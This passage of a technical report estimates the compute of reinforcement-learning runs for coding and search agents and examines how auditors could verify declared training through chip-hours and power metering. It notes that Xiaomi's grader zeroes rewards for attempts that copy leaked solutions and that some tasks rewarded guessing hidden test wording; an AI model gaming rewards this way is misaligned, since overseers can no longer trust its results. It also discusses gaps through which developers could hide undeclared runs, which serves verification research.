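Across ten layers, attention takes about 820,000 FLOP for each preceding token. The ordinary parameter multiplications take 84 billion FLOP per token, so attention equals them when about 103,000 tokens precede the current one. In a rollout of 130,000 tokens, the average token has 65,000 before it, so attention adds about 60% to the compute. Over Xiaomi's range of lengths, it adds 50% to 70%. The increase would be larger if a few rollouts were much longer than the rest (the limit is a million tokens) and smaller where the software splits a rollout into separate dialogues.

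These numbers depend heavily on the design. With global attention in all 70 layers, attention would have taken more than four times as much compute as the parameters. If a recipe states only the active parameters and the token count, an auditor can't tell these cases apart.

### Partial rollouts and discarded groups

R1-Zero's chips had to wait for the longest rollouts to finish. A common way to avoid this is to interrupt the unfinished rollouts once enough others are ready for an update. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that can either discard the unfinished text and restart those tasks with the new weights, or keep the text, called a partial rollout, and resume from where the model stopped.

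Discarding unfinished rollouts ensures that all the training data comes from the current model, but the chips have then generated tokens that are never used in an update. Xiaomi resumes the rollouts instead, which requires extra computation. The model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed, and these results no longer match once the weights change, so it must process the whole unfinished rollout again before continuing.

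If updates interrupt a rollout *n* times at even intervals, the model rereads a total of *n*/2 times the rollout's final length, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Each interruption therefore adds about 1 FLOP per parameter per token to the original 8. Xiaomi lets training data lag up to four updates behind the current model, so the addition can hardly exceed 4. The average addition was probably far lower, because many agent tasks finish in minutes, while the average step took at most just under five hours. Xiaomi chose large batches partly to make updates, and therefore rereading, less frequent.

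Discarded groups are a bigger gap in the recipe. Like DAPO, Xiaomi's software replaces any group whose attempts all pass or all fail:

groups generated = groups needed ÷ share of groups kept

The 1,568 tasks per step include only the groups that Xiaomi kept. If it kept half, the model attempted 3,136 tasks per step and generated twice as many rollouts as the recipe lists. Xiaomi must track the share kept for each data source, because it adjusts its scheduling to those shares, but it published no average for the run.

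The live dashboard wouldn't have helped an auditor work out how much text the model had generated, because it counted only the rollouts used for training and left out the discarded ones. Its count for Pro at step 12 was exactly 12 × 25,088, or about 301,000 samples, which agrees with the recipe. Flash's count matches in the same way.

The next table adds up this work for Pro, using a deliberately high figure for rereading and an assumed 50% for the groups kept.

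| Work | FLOP per active parameter per token | In a simple recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts used in training | 2 | Yes |
| Updating the weights | 6 | Yes |
| Rereading after four interruptions | 4 | No |
| Generating discarded groups, if half are kept | 2 | No |
| Attention on top of all this | 7 to 10 | Only with the layer design and rollout lengths |
| Total | 21 to 24 | |

This is nearly three times the original 8, but at $2 per chip-hour it brings Pro's utilization to only 1.6% to 2.4%, so other factors must account for most of the shortfall.

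### The grader

Grading took 12.7% of Pro's cost, or about $333,000, which is more than DeepSeek reported spending on everything between V3 and R1. A recipe that describes only the trained model and its rollouts would omit this cost.

The heavy compute use comes from using agents as judges. A test can show that two programs work but not that one of them is a clumsy patch. For most coding tasks, Xiaomi puts all 16 attempts in one workspace, where a grading model reads the code, compares the attempts and sometimes runs further tests. It checks for unnecessary changes and side effects, and ranks the attempts that passed. An attempt gets zero reward if the grading model confirms that it copied a leaked solution.

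The ranking then shifts credit among the successful attempts. Xiaomi's version of the advantage is the reward minus the group average, without the division by the standard deviation. The grader assigns each passing attempt a quality factor *f* between 0 and 1, and the software calculates

new advantage = λ × *f* × old advantage

where λ is the sum of the old advantages of the passing attempts, divided by the sum of *f* × old advantage for the same attempts. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so that each has an advantage of 0.5, and the grader gives them factors of 1 and 0.5. Then λ is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, and the new advantages are 0.67 and 0.33. The total is still 1, but the cleaner solution has twice the weight. In practice Xiaomi also caps λ and shifts the results so that the group averages zero.

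For coding tasks that the model usually solves, Xiaomi uses a method that takes less compute. An agent studies several attempts at a task in advance and writes a scoring guide, which a grader applies to one rollout at a time during training. Generating those attempts is more inference that a recipe for the main run would leave out.

Grading can also save compute. Xiaomi trained Flash on coding tasks alone, with and without the comparison of whole groups. Without the comparison, the model took more and more turns, its rollouts lengthened quickly, and progress stalled. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly level and scores were still improving at step 52. An auditor therefore can't account for grading by adding a fixed percentage to a recipe, because the grader also changes the length of the rollouts.

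### Slow tasks, crashes and the training half

Across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources, the average time per rollout varied by a factor of 66 and the average number of generated tokens by a factor of 90. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when 64 GPUs trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics in a system that waits for every rollout to finish, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

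Xiaomi avoids much of this waiting. It starts more of the slow tasks early, interrupts unfinished rollouts, and moves a rollout's cache to ordinary memory while a tool runs so that the chip can work on other rollouts. These methods work less well just after a start, when few long rollouts are far enough along. In Xiaomi's tests, the first batch took 1.8 times as long to collect as a batch in continuous operation.

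After every crash, the run goes through that slow start again, although Xiaomi reuses some finished rollouts to shorten it. Both runs crashed several times. Faulty GPU memory stopped both, Flash lost part of the cluster that ran its security tasks, and Pro had to restart after losing its network connection to the grader. Late in Flash's run, the longer rollouts filled the memory of the machines that pack them into training batches. Xiaomi charts these interruptions but doesn't give the total chip-hours they took, and an auditor could not predict the interruptions from the recipe.

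The rollouts' low utilization is believable, given slow generation, idle time and crashes. The updates' low utilization is harder to explain, because updates don't have to process tokens one at a time as generation does. Updates took 43.5% of Pro's cost. If a chip-hour cost $2, the chips doing them ran at only 1.5% to 2.4% of their maximum, even with attention included. DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 reached 23%, measured against a higher maximum.

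Xiaomi's account includes some causes of the low utilization. The software keeps part of the training state in ordinary memory and copies it to the chips for each update. Work can also spread very unevenly across the model's blocks. In one failure, a group of chips received more than 30 times the average number of tokens at a single layer. Neither seems enough to explain a tenfold gap. With 4,000 chips and about $6 per chip-hour, utilization for the updates would be 5% to 7%, which is still low but far more believable, and this is further evidence that $2 per chip-hour is the wrong price.

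### Shares of time, cost and FLOP

Published figures for the share of reinforcement learning spent on rollouts range from a quarter to over 95%, largely because they are shares of different totals.

| Source | What the share measures | Rollouts' share |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: 2 of every 8 FLOP | FLOP | 25% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Cost | 43.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training time, with rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
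| He and colleagues, coding | Time per step, with rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues, mathematics | Time per step, with rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |

With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, He and colleagues found that the share exceeded 95%.

Updates need three times as many FLOP as rollouts, but Pro's two stages cost almost the same. If all chips had the same price, the updates must have used them about three times as efficiently. Applying the same reasoning to the 91% share gives a ratio of at least 30. Slow generation and idle chips both contribute to that ratio. Zhang and colleagues cut the idle share of their rollout phase from 74% to under 6% by changing the schedule.

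A stage's share of the time equals its share of the chip-hours only when all the chips work on one stage at a time. In a fully asynchronous system, some chips can generate rollouts without pause while others update the weights. Rollouts then take up 100% of the time but perhaps half of the chip-hours. Gholipour and colleagues add that the share varies with the size of the model, the task, the number of attempts and the compute needed for grading, so one developer's figure is a poor guide to another's. An auditor should ask for chip-hours by stage, with idle time listed separately.

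Even those would hold only for one version of the software. RhymeRL, a system built by He and colleagues, exploits the fact that a model trained repeatedly on the same tasks tends to repeat itself. Between 75% and 95% of the tokens in a response also appeared in the model's previous response to that task. RhymeRL uses the old response as a draft, so the model can check many tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast. A developer that adopted such a system without declaring it could complete the same recipe in as little as 38% of the chip-hours and use the rest for an undeclared run.

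Rollouts and grading, which are both inference, made up 56.5% of the cost of Pro's reinforcement learning run. The choice of unit matters even more when comparing the run with pre-training. Xiaomi pre-trained Pro on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 8-FLOP estimate for the reinforcement learning is less than 0.5% of that. But if Xiaomi's chips ran pre-training at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, they needed about 6 million chip-hours. The reinforcement learning then took between 7% and 21% as many chip-hours, depending on whether the estimate uses the 4,000 chips or the $2 price.

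## Small open runs: how little compute improves an agent

MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14 points on its coding benchmark from a run that took at least 435,000 chip-hours. A developer that wanted to hide training could use a far smaller run. An auditor therefore needs to know the smallest run that can noticeably improve an agent before choosing a tolerance. The best evidence comes from groups that publish their hardware, hours and test scores.

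### Four documented runs

DeepSWE is a coding agent that the research group Agentica and the cloud company Together AI released in July 2025. (The benchmark on which Xiaomi tested MiMo has the same name.) According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the developers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 tasks from real software projects. Each step used 64 tasks with 8 rollouts each. After about 200 steps, which took six days on 64 H100s, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a problem reported in a real project. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests.

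The other three runs started from Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and much smaller model. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained it on sets of 512 coding tasks to measure how much harm faulty tasks do. Each run took 80 steps of 128 rollouts on a single server with eight AMD MI355X chips. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a web-search agent in two stages, first by having the model imitate search transcripts and then by having it practise searching through reinforcement learning. The agent was tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions that take long web searches to answer. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B also in two stages, with transcripts from its MiMo models.

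| Run | Starting model | Chips | Chip-hours | Benchmark | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 64 H100s | 9,216 | SWE-bench Verified | 23, 42 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, original tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 MI355Xs | 168 to 401 | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | 57.2, 60.2 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, checked tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 MI355Xs | 168 to 401 | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | 57.2, 62.6 |
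| Glasseek, imitation | Qwen3.5-9B | — | 240 | BrowseComp | 18.3, 55.5 |
| Glasseek, reinforcement learning | Glasseek after imitation | — | 1,536 | BrowseComp | 55.5, 61.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, imitation | Qwen3.5-9B | H100s (assumed) | 3,000 to 6,000 (calculated) | SWE-bench Verified | 60.0, 61.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, reinforcement learning on coding | The same model after imitation | — | Not estimated | SWE-bench Verified | 61.1, 66.2 |

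The calculated figure comes from the 77.4 billion tokens of transcripts that *MiMo-V2.6* lists, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20% to 40% utilization.

The MI355X has about 2.5 times the H100's maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic, so the runs by Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the equivalent of 430 to 1,020 H100-hours. One server finishes such a run in one or two days.

The two rows from Zhang, Xu and colleagues also show how much results can vary with about the same compute. Many coding tasks have a hidden test that rejects correct solutions. In one, the test required a warning message whose exact wording wasn't in the task description, so training rewarded the model for guessing it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues removed or repaired such tasks, then compared training on the checked tasks with training on a set of original tasks of equal size and difficulty. The checked tasks raised the average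 score on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with other programming languages, by 3.9 points, and the original tasks raised it by 1.4.

Checking with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost at least $1.30 per task, or about $2,600 for the 2,000 tasks. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run cost $340 to $800. Most of the money therefore went to computation on other companies' chips, which an audit of the developer's own data centre would miss.

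### How gains grow with compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives a formula for the return on additional training. Its 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, on Nvidia's GB200 chips, led to a training recipe called ScaleRL. The researchers fitted the results of each run to a curve that rises and then levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R is the share of test problems the model solves, and R₀ is the share it solved before training. The other three parameters describe the run:

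- A is the ceiling, the score that the run approaches however long it continues.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain.
- B is the steepness of the rise around that midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 1,000 chip-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 45% after 1,000 chip-hours and 54% after 4,000. Another 4,000 chip-hours raise it by only 3 points, to 57%.

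Some recipe changes raise the ceiling, A, while others mainly save compute. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised A from 52% to 61%. Letting the chips keep generating rollouts during updates barely changed A but increased B, so the model got close to the same ceiling sooner.

The largest test of the formula was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. An inspector with a developer's own curves could use the same method to estimate how much improvement an unexplained block of chip-hours might have produced.

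To find the compute needed for a fraction *f* of the possible gain, one can rearrange the formula:

C = C_mid × (*f* ÷ (1 − *f*))^(1/B)

With B = 1, reaching a fifth of the gain takes a quarter of C_mid, and reaching four-fifths takes four times C_mid, or 16 times as much compute. Under this formula, any amount of training gives some gain, so setting a lower limit requires deciding how much gain matters.

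The study is weakest on small runs, which an auditor would find hardest to detect. The researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including the earliest part of a run made the fits less stable. Based on the chips' maximum speeds, that is equivalent to about 3,800 H100-hours, more than either Glasseek or Zhang, Xu and colleagues used for a whole run. The experiments were also mostly on mathematics, with test problems from the same collection as the training problems.

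*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* reports scores from earlier in a run. The model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, was trained to write short programs and tested on the HumanEval+ benchmark.

| Training step | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 1,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 42.1 | 65.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

More than half of the total gain came in the first 5% of steps, and about 80% came in the first 20%. The ScaleRL curve fits these numbers well. If A is 82.8%, fitting the curve to the scores at steps 100 and 400 gives a B of about 0.85 and a C_mid of about 73 steps. The curve then predicts 79.1% at step 1,100, close to the measured 80.0%. Part of the early gain may only be the model learning the required answer format, since it started from a base model.

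Agents can also get worse if they train for too long. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained models on the original tasks, the models' score on a development set rose from 46.8% to 52.5% by step 30, then fell to 48.0% by step 80.

### Improving a model after training

The October 2026 paper claims that a finished reinforcement learning run can yield a better model than any checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) from that run. Despite its title, it doesn't claim that reinforcement learning works without training. Its method, SURGE, combines an accurate checkpoint, called the anchor, with one from the same run that gives shorter answers, called the donor.

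SURGE first takes each checkpoint's weights and subtracts the weights from the start of reinforcement learning, which leaves the changes that training made. It then uses singular value decomposition to split the anchor's changes into components ordered by size. The new model keeps the largest components, which make up about 95% of the total squared size of those changes, and takes everything outside them from the donor.

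For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 50.8% to 54.2%. The competition has 30 problems and the researchers sampled four answers to each, so the improvement is four more correct answers out of 120. The average over nine mathematics benchmarks, which is better evidence, rose by 2.1 points. On HumanEval+, the combined Olmo model scored 83.7%, against 82.8% for the best checkpoint.

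Combining the two checkpoints takes about 40 seconds on one A6000, or 0.01 chip-hours. The researchers compared this with a whole training step of JustRL, the recipe whose rollouts they had timed.

| Part of the step | First model, A6000-hours | Second model, A6000-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 1.60 | 2.46 |
| Recalculating token probabilities | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Four weight updates | 0.57 | 1.24 |
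| Total | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Timing generation with larger batches lowered the totals to 1.5 and 3.3. The first model's anchor checkpoint came from step 3,600, so by these figures the run took 5,300 to 8,400 A6000-hours to reach that step. An A6000 has about a sixth of an H100's maximum speed, so this is roughly 800 to 1,300 H100-hours for a very small model.

SURGE can't create an agent by itself because it needs checkpoints from an earlier run. But a developer could apply it to a declared run and get a slightly better undeclared model in under a minute, which compute accounting could never detect. The researchers tested it only on mathematics and short programs, so its value for agents is unknown.

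### What the minimum depends on

The starting model matters most. DeepSWE needed 9,216 chip-hours to reach 42% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released seven months later with less than a third as many parameters, scored 60% in Xiaomi's tests before Xiaomi trained it. Anyone who could download the newer model got a better coding agent without any further training. An audit of that person's compute would miss the training Alibaba had already done.

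Imitating transcripts can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Glasseek's imitation stage took about 6 chip-hours for each point gained on BrowseComp, and its reinforcement learning took about 250. Imitation came first, when there was more to gain, and its figure excludes the compute used to produce the transcripts. A comparison of coding agents in *SWE-Master* (2026) also favors imitation. One agent trained from Qwen3-32B by imitation alone scored 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified, ten points more than DeepSWE.

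Imitation doesn't always prepare a model well for reinforcement learning, though. Together AI reports that Agentica also tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first been trained to imitate transcripts from Claude models. None had improved after 100 steps.

The compute needed also depends on how broad the skill is. A small run may improve one skill and leave others unchanged or worse. With the original tasks, the models trained by Zhang, Xu and colleagues gained 3 points on SWE-bench Verified but nothing on SWE-bench Pro. When Pang and colleagues used a standard algorithm for Glasseek's second stage, the model improved on three benchmarks but fell from 55.5% to 47.0% on BrowseComp.

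Gains from training are hard to judge because an agent's score also depends on its harness (the program that connects the model to its tools), the number of attempts it gets, and chance. Xiaomi tested Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified with seven harnesses, and the model's score ranged from 36.4% to 60.6%, a larger difference than DeepSWE gained from training. DeepSWE's score rose from 42% to 59% when it made 16 attempts at each task and other software helped choose the best one, which takes extra inference but no further training of the agent. Three runs on the same checked tasks, with different random seeds, gained 1.0, 2.7 and 3.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, so a gain of a few points in a single run could be luck.

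### A range for the smallest run that matters

The case for a usable lower limit depends on training for broad skills and long tasks, which takes more compute and fairly consistent amounts of it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B as a coding agent on 128 A100s for six to eight days. That run took 18,400 to 24,600 chip-hours, or about 5,800 to 7,800 H100-hours when converted using the chips' maximum speeds. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes a similar run on 32 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which took about 8,600 chip-hours, or 19,500 H100-hours. DeepSWE falls between them at 9,216 H100-hours.

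The two runs are even closer in compute per step. A step in the B200 run took 2,353 seconds on 32 chips, equivalent to about 48 H100-hours, while DeepSWE's steps averaged 46. Both runs used batches of 64. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that an auditor can estimate the compute used per step from another run with a similar model size, batch size and type of task.

These runs also need a lot of CPU computing. DeepSWE's developers ran 512 isolated software environments in parallel for each step, on a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 CPU cores. An inspector could look for that activity as well as chip-hours.

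The case against a limit is that a narrow improvement needs only one eight-chip server for a day or two. Such a run could easily stay below both limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even at full speed, the longest run by Zhang, Xu and colleagues would have performed less than 4 × 10²¹ FLOP at 16-bit precision, below the 10²² at which the treaty would require monitoring. DeepSWE's run would have exceeded that threshold only if utilization was above 30%, far higher than the estimates for R1-Zero and MiMo. The 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored could repeat DeepSWE's training in 24 days at the same speed per chip.

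The number of chip-hours needed is also falling. The sampling method in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* cut the 32-billion-parameter run from about 8,600 chip-hours to 5,500 for the same score. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a training system two to four times as fast as existing ones.

A reasonable range for the smallest run that matters is therefore 500 to 10,000 H100-hours. At the lower end, a developer can raise the score of a 9-billion-parameter model that is already a fair agent by about five points on one type of task. At the upper end, a developer can nearly double the number of software tasks that an older 32-billion-parameter model solves. An auditor concerned only with broad agents at the scale of MiMo-V2.6-Pro could look for runs of hundreds of thousands of chip-hours.

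The range assumes that:

- the developer starts from a capable model that it already has or can download;
- other people or earlier declared work supplied the tasks, and any transcripts used for imitation;
- the run succeeds the first time, so failed attempts and experiments add nothing;
- training software is about as efficient as in the 2025 and 2026 runs described here;
- differences in maximum speed are a fair way to convert other chips' hours to H100-hours.

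If the speed-up in *SWE-Universe* became standard, the upper end would drop to between 2,500 and 5,000 chip-hours. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 chips, the 50,000 unexplained chip-hours would be enough for five runs at the current upper end or a hundred at the lower end.

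## RAND's accounting proposal and the uncertainty in chip utilization

To notice a run of 10,000 chip-hours, an auditor has to account, with very little error, for everything else the chips did. Baker and colleagues give the most detailed description of how to do this in an appendix to their RAND working paper, which sets out three methods. They had in mind rules on thousands of chips running for several months, and they say that much of the technology still needs development and testing.

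| Method | How the auditor measures total use | How much of it the declared work explains | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Count the hours in which chips were active | Declared FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per hour × MFU) | The best MFU the workload could reach |
| Power | Estimate the number of operations from power draw | Declared FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU) | Operations per joule, and how much work the software repeats |
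| Signatures | Count the hours in which chips were active | Hours whose pattern of power use or data traffic fits a declared workload | The pattern each declared workload should produce |

Verifiers can't simply read utilization from the chips. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that today's data-centre GPUs keep no tamper-evident record of their use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the counters. They tried sending puzzles to a GPU and timing the answers, since a busy chip takes longer to respond. They regard the results as rough indicators of use, not proof.

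### Counting chip-hours

The chip-hour method uses the same formula as the R1-Zero estimate, but the auditor chooses the utilization by assuming that the declared work ran efficiently. Developers also make this calculation for their own purposes. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), for example, divides a run's FLOP by its MFU to compare how much chip time different model designs need.

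Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that can each perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, the run would take 2.8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization it would take about 6.9 million, and at 30% about 9.3 million.

| Auditor assumes | Chips achieved | Expected chip-hours | Chip-hours used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 6.94 million | 9.26 million | An honest developer can't explain 2.3 million chip-hours |
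| 30% | 40% | 9.26 million | 6.94 million | Another 2.3 million chip-hours of undeclared work would leave no remainder |

At 40% utilization, 2.3 million chip-hours yield 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training outright. The same chip-hours would be enough for 230 agent-training runs of 10,000 chip-hours each. If the chips achieved 39% utilization instead of 40%, the difference would be nearly 180,000 chip-hours. To notice a single 10,000-chip-hour run, the auditor would have to know the utilization to within about 0.06 percentage points.

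Baker and colleagues would rather overestimate chip utilization than underestimate it, so that a developer cannot hide hours of chip use by running more efficiently than the auditor expected. However, honest developers with slower software will then have many hours left unexplained.

A fixed default can also mislead an auditor who works from chip-hours to FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's compute as

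FLOP = maximum FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

and, if they have no measurement of utilization, that they use a default or an estimate from power draw. With a default of 40%, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours would become 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about fifteen times the figure from its recipe, if its rollouts averaged 6,000 tokens.

### Why utilization varies so much

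Baker and colleagues give a range for chip utilization of below 1% to around 90%. Workloads that consist almost entirely of large matrix multiplications are at the top of this range. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran only these multiplications on an Nvidia A100, and the chip performed 247 trillion 16-bit operations per second out of a possible 312 trillion, or 79%. With 8-bit numbers, the chip ran faster but reached only 49% of its maximum, which is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers.

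Utilization is lowest for workloads limited by how fast the chip can read its memory. *LatentMoE* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB200 can perform 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers but can read only 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. To be fully used, it must perform 1,250 operations for every byte it reads. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, so each byte of weights requires four operations per token. The chip therefore has to process about 310 tokens each time it reads the weights. Its utilization can't exceed about 10% with 32 tokens, or about 0.3% with one.

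Models that use only some of their blocks for each token need still larger batches. *LatentMoE* gives the example of a model that sends each token through 8 of 128 blocks. The average block processes a sixteenth of the tokens, so the batch has to contain about 5,000. Reading the key-value cache lowers utilization further, because each rollout has its own cache and one read can't serve several rollouts.

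How close a chip gets to these limits depends on the software. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares two ways of running the same audio model on one H100. Standard software that handled requests one after another achieved an MFU of 0.096%, while a serving system that combined many requests achieved 9.95%. An auditor who took the first figure as normal would allow about a hundred times as many chip-hours as the second system needed.

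Low utilization is also normal for some kinds of training. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% for a model that recommends videos. Such models do many lookups in large tables and comparatively little arithmetic.

Chips in a large training run must also exchange their results, and each step takes as long as the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites evidence that overheating chips and congested network links can cut throughput by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Even a working chip slows its clock when it gets too hot. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. In the 10²⁵ FLOP example, a lasting difference of 1% would amount to 69,000 chip-hours.

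Some of the variation comes from how people calculate MFU. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) trained a model with DeepSeek-V3's design using 8-bit numbers at 368 trillion FLOP per second per H100. That is 37% of the chip's 16-bit maximum but only 19% to 24% of its 8-bit maximum, depending on the version of the chip. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit maximum, which is useful for comparing speeds but doesn't show how much of the chip's capacity was used.

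Researchers also count the declared FLOP differently. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* includes attention and gets 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, while the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives 48.2 billion. An auditor who takes the declared FLOP from one convention and the MFU from the other will be wrong by about 20% from that mismatch alone.

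### Why rollouts widen the range

During pre-training, the batch stays about the same size, so one utilization figure can describe most of the run. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes how the batch shrinks during rollouts as shorter answers finish. By the GB200 arithmetic, if a chip starts a step with 310 rollouts and ends it with 3, its maximum possible utilization falls from 100% to 1%.

Because of this wide range, a reinforcement-learning run can create as much slack as a far larger pre-training run. Suppose the developer in the example also declares 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, a hundredth of its pre-training compute. At 1% to 10% utilization, Epoch AI's lower range, this should take between 280,000 and 2.8 million chip-hours. That difference of 2.5 million chip-hours is slightly larger than the difference between running all of pre-training at 30% utilization and at 40%.

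An auditor can't always narrow the range by asking the developer for its MFU, because training software often reports the figure for only part of the work. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that the MFU reported by VERL, a common framework for reinforcement learning, covers only the weight updates, not rollouts or the reference model. *ThunderSync* (2026) also counts only the training chips' FLOP, but divides them by the length of the whole step, including the time those chips spend waiting for rollouts. The same run could therefore have a much lower MFU by the second definition.

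In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 chips, rollouts took 40,000 chip-hours at 10% utilization and updates took 30,000 at 40%. If the auditor received only the 40% figure and applied it to both, the expected total would be 40,000 chip-hours. The developer actually used 70,000, so the remaining 30,000 would look like undeclared work.

### Estimating operations from power

The power method avoids guessing the utilization. Chips draw more power when they calculate, so the auditor meters the power and estimates the number of operations:

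operations = ∫ power(*t*) × operations per joule(*t*) d*t*

An idle chip still draws some power, but the auditor can subtract that power and count no operations for the idle time. Long waits for slow rollouts then distort an estimate based on power much less than they distort a count of chip-hours.

The method counts every operation the chips performed, including the recomputation that saves memory during training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a developer could use the gap between the operations a training run requires and those the chips perform to hide illicit work. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer can attribute the difference to recomputation, and the auditor can't tell from the total whether some of the extra work went to a different training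 run.

Baker and colleagues would handle this by capping the ratio of hardware operations to model operations (HFU ÷ MFU), though the result depends heavily on the cap.

| Highest ratio allowed | Operations explained | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no recomputation | 1 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.33, one repeated forward pass | 1.33 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | None |

With a cap of 1, a developer that recomputes for good reasons has to explain extra compute equal to half of what it declared, while a developer that does no recomputation could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else if the cap were 1.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verification agreement could forbid developers from exceeding the chosen ratio. They note that banning recomputation would make training substantially less efficient.

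The strictest versions of the chip-hour and power methods therefore conflict for training. Under the strictest chip-hour method, an auditor expects a developer to train as efficiently as possible, which usually involves some recomputation, but the strictest power method allows no recomputation.

Inference is easier to check because it has no backward pass and so doesn't recalculate discarded results. The ratio is normally 1, and the auditor doesn't have to choose a cap. This should help with rollouts and grading, which accounted for more than half the cost of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning. But if the model rereads interrupted agentic rollouts, as MiMo did, the auditor has to add that work to the declared total or raise the ratio above 1.

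### How precise a power meter can be

The difficult part of the formula is the number of operations per joule. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on A100s and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format had the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.9, because some values make more circuits switch than others. Where the chip kept its data mattered little in this test. The researchers couldn't control the clock speed, but estimate that it adds a factor of about 1.5.

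If the auditor knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. An honest workload could fall anywhere in it, so the auditor has to accept any energy reading up to the top. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much additional work this could leave unnoticed:

operations not ruled out = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy of an additional operation

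The overhead is the power the chip draws without calculating, which they estimate at 60 to 101 watts. The additional work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The next table gives the worst case over all levels of declared use, as a multiple of what the chip could do in the declared number format running at full speed throughout.

| What the auditor can rely on | Work not ruled out |
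|---|---|
| A power meter and a check of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also re-running the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also an assumption that undeclared work resembles a measured language-model workload | 0.071 |
| Also knowing that the chip stayed ready for work throughout | 0.059 |

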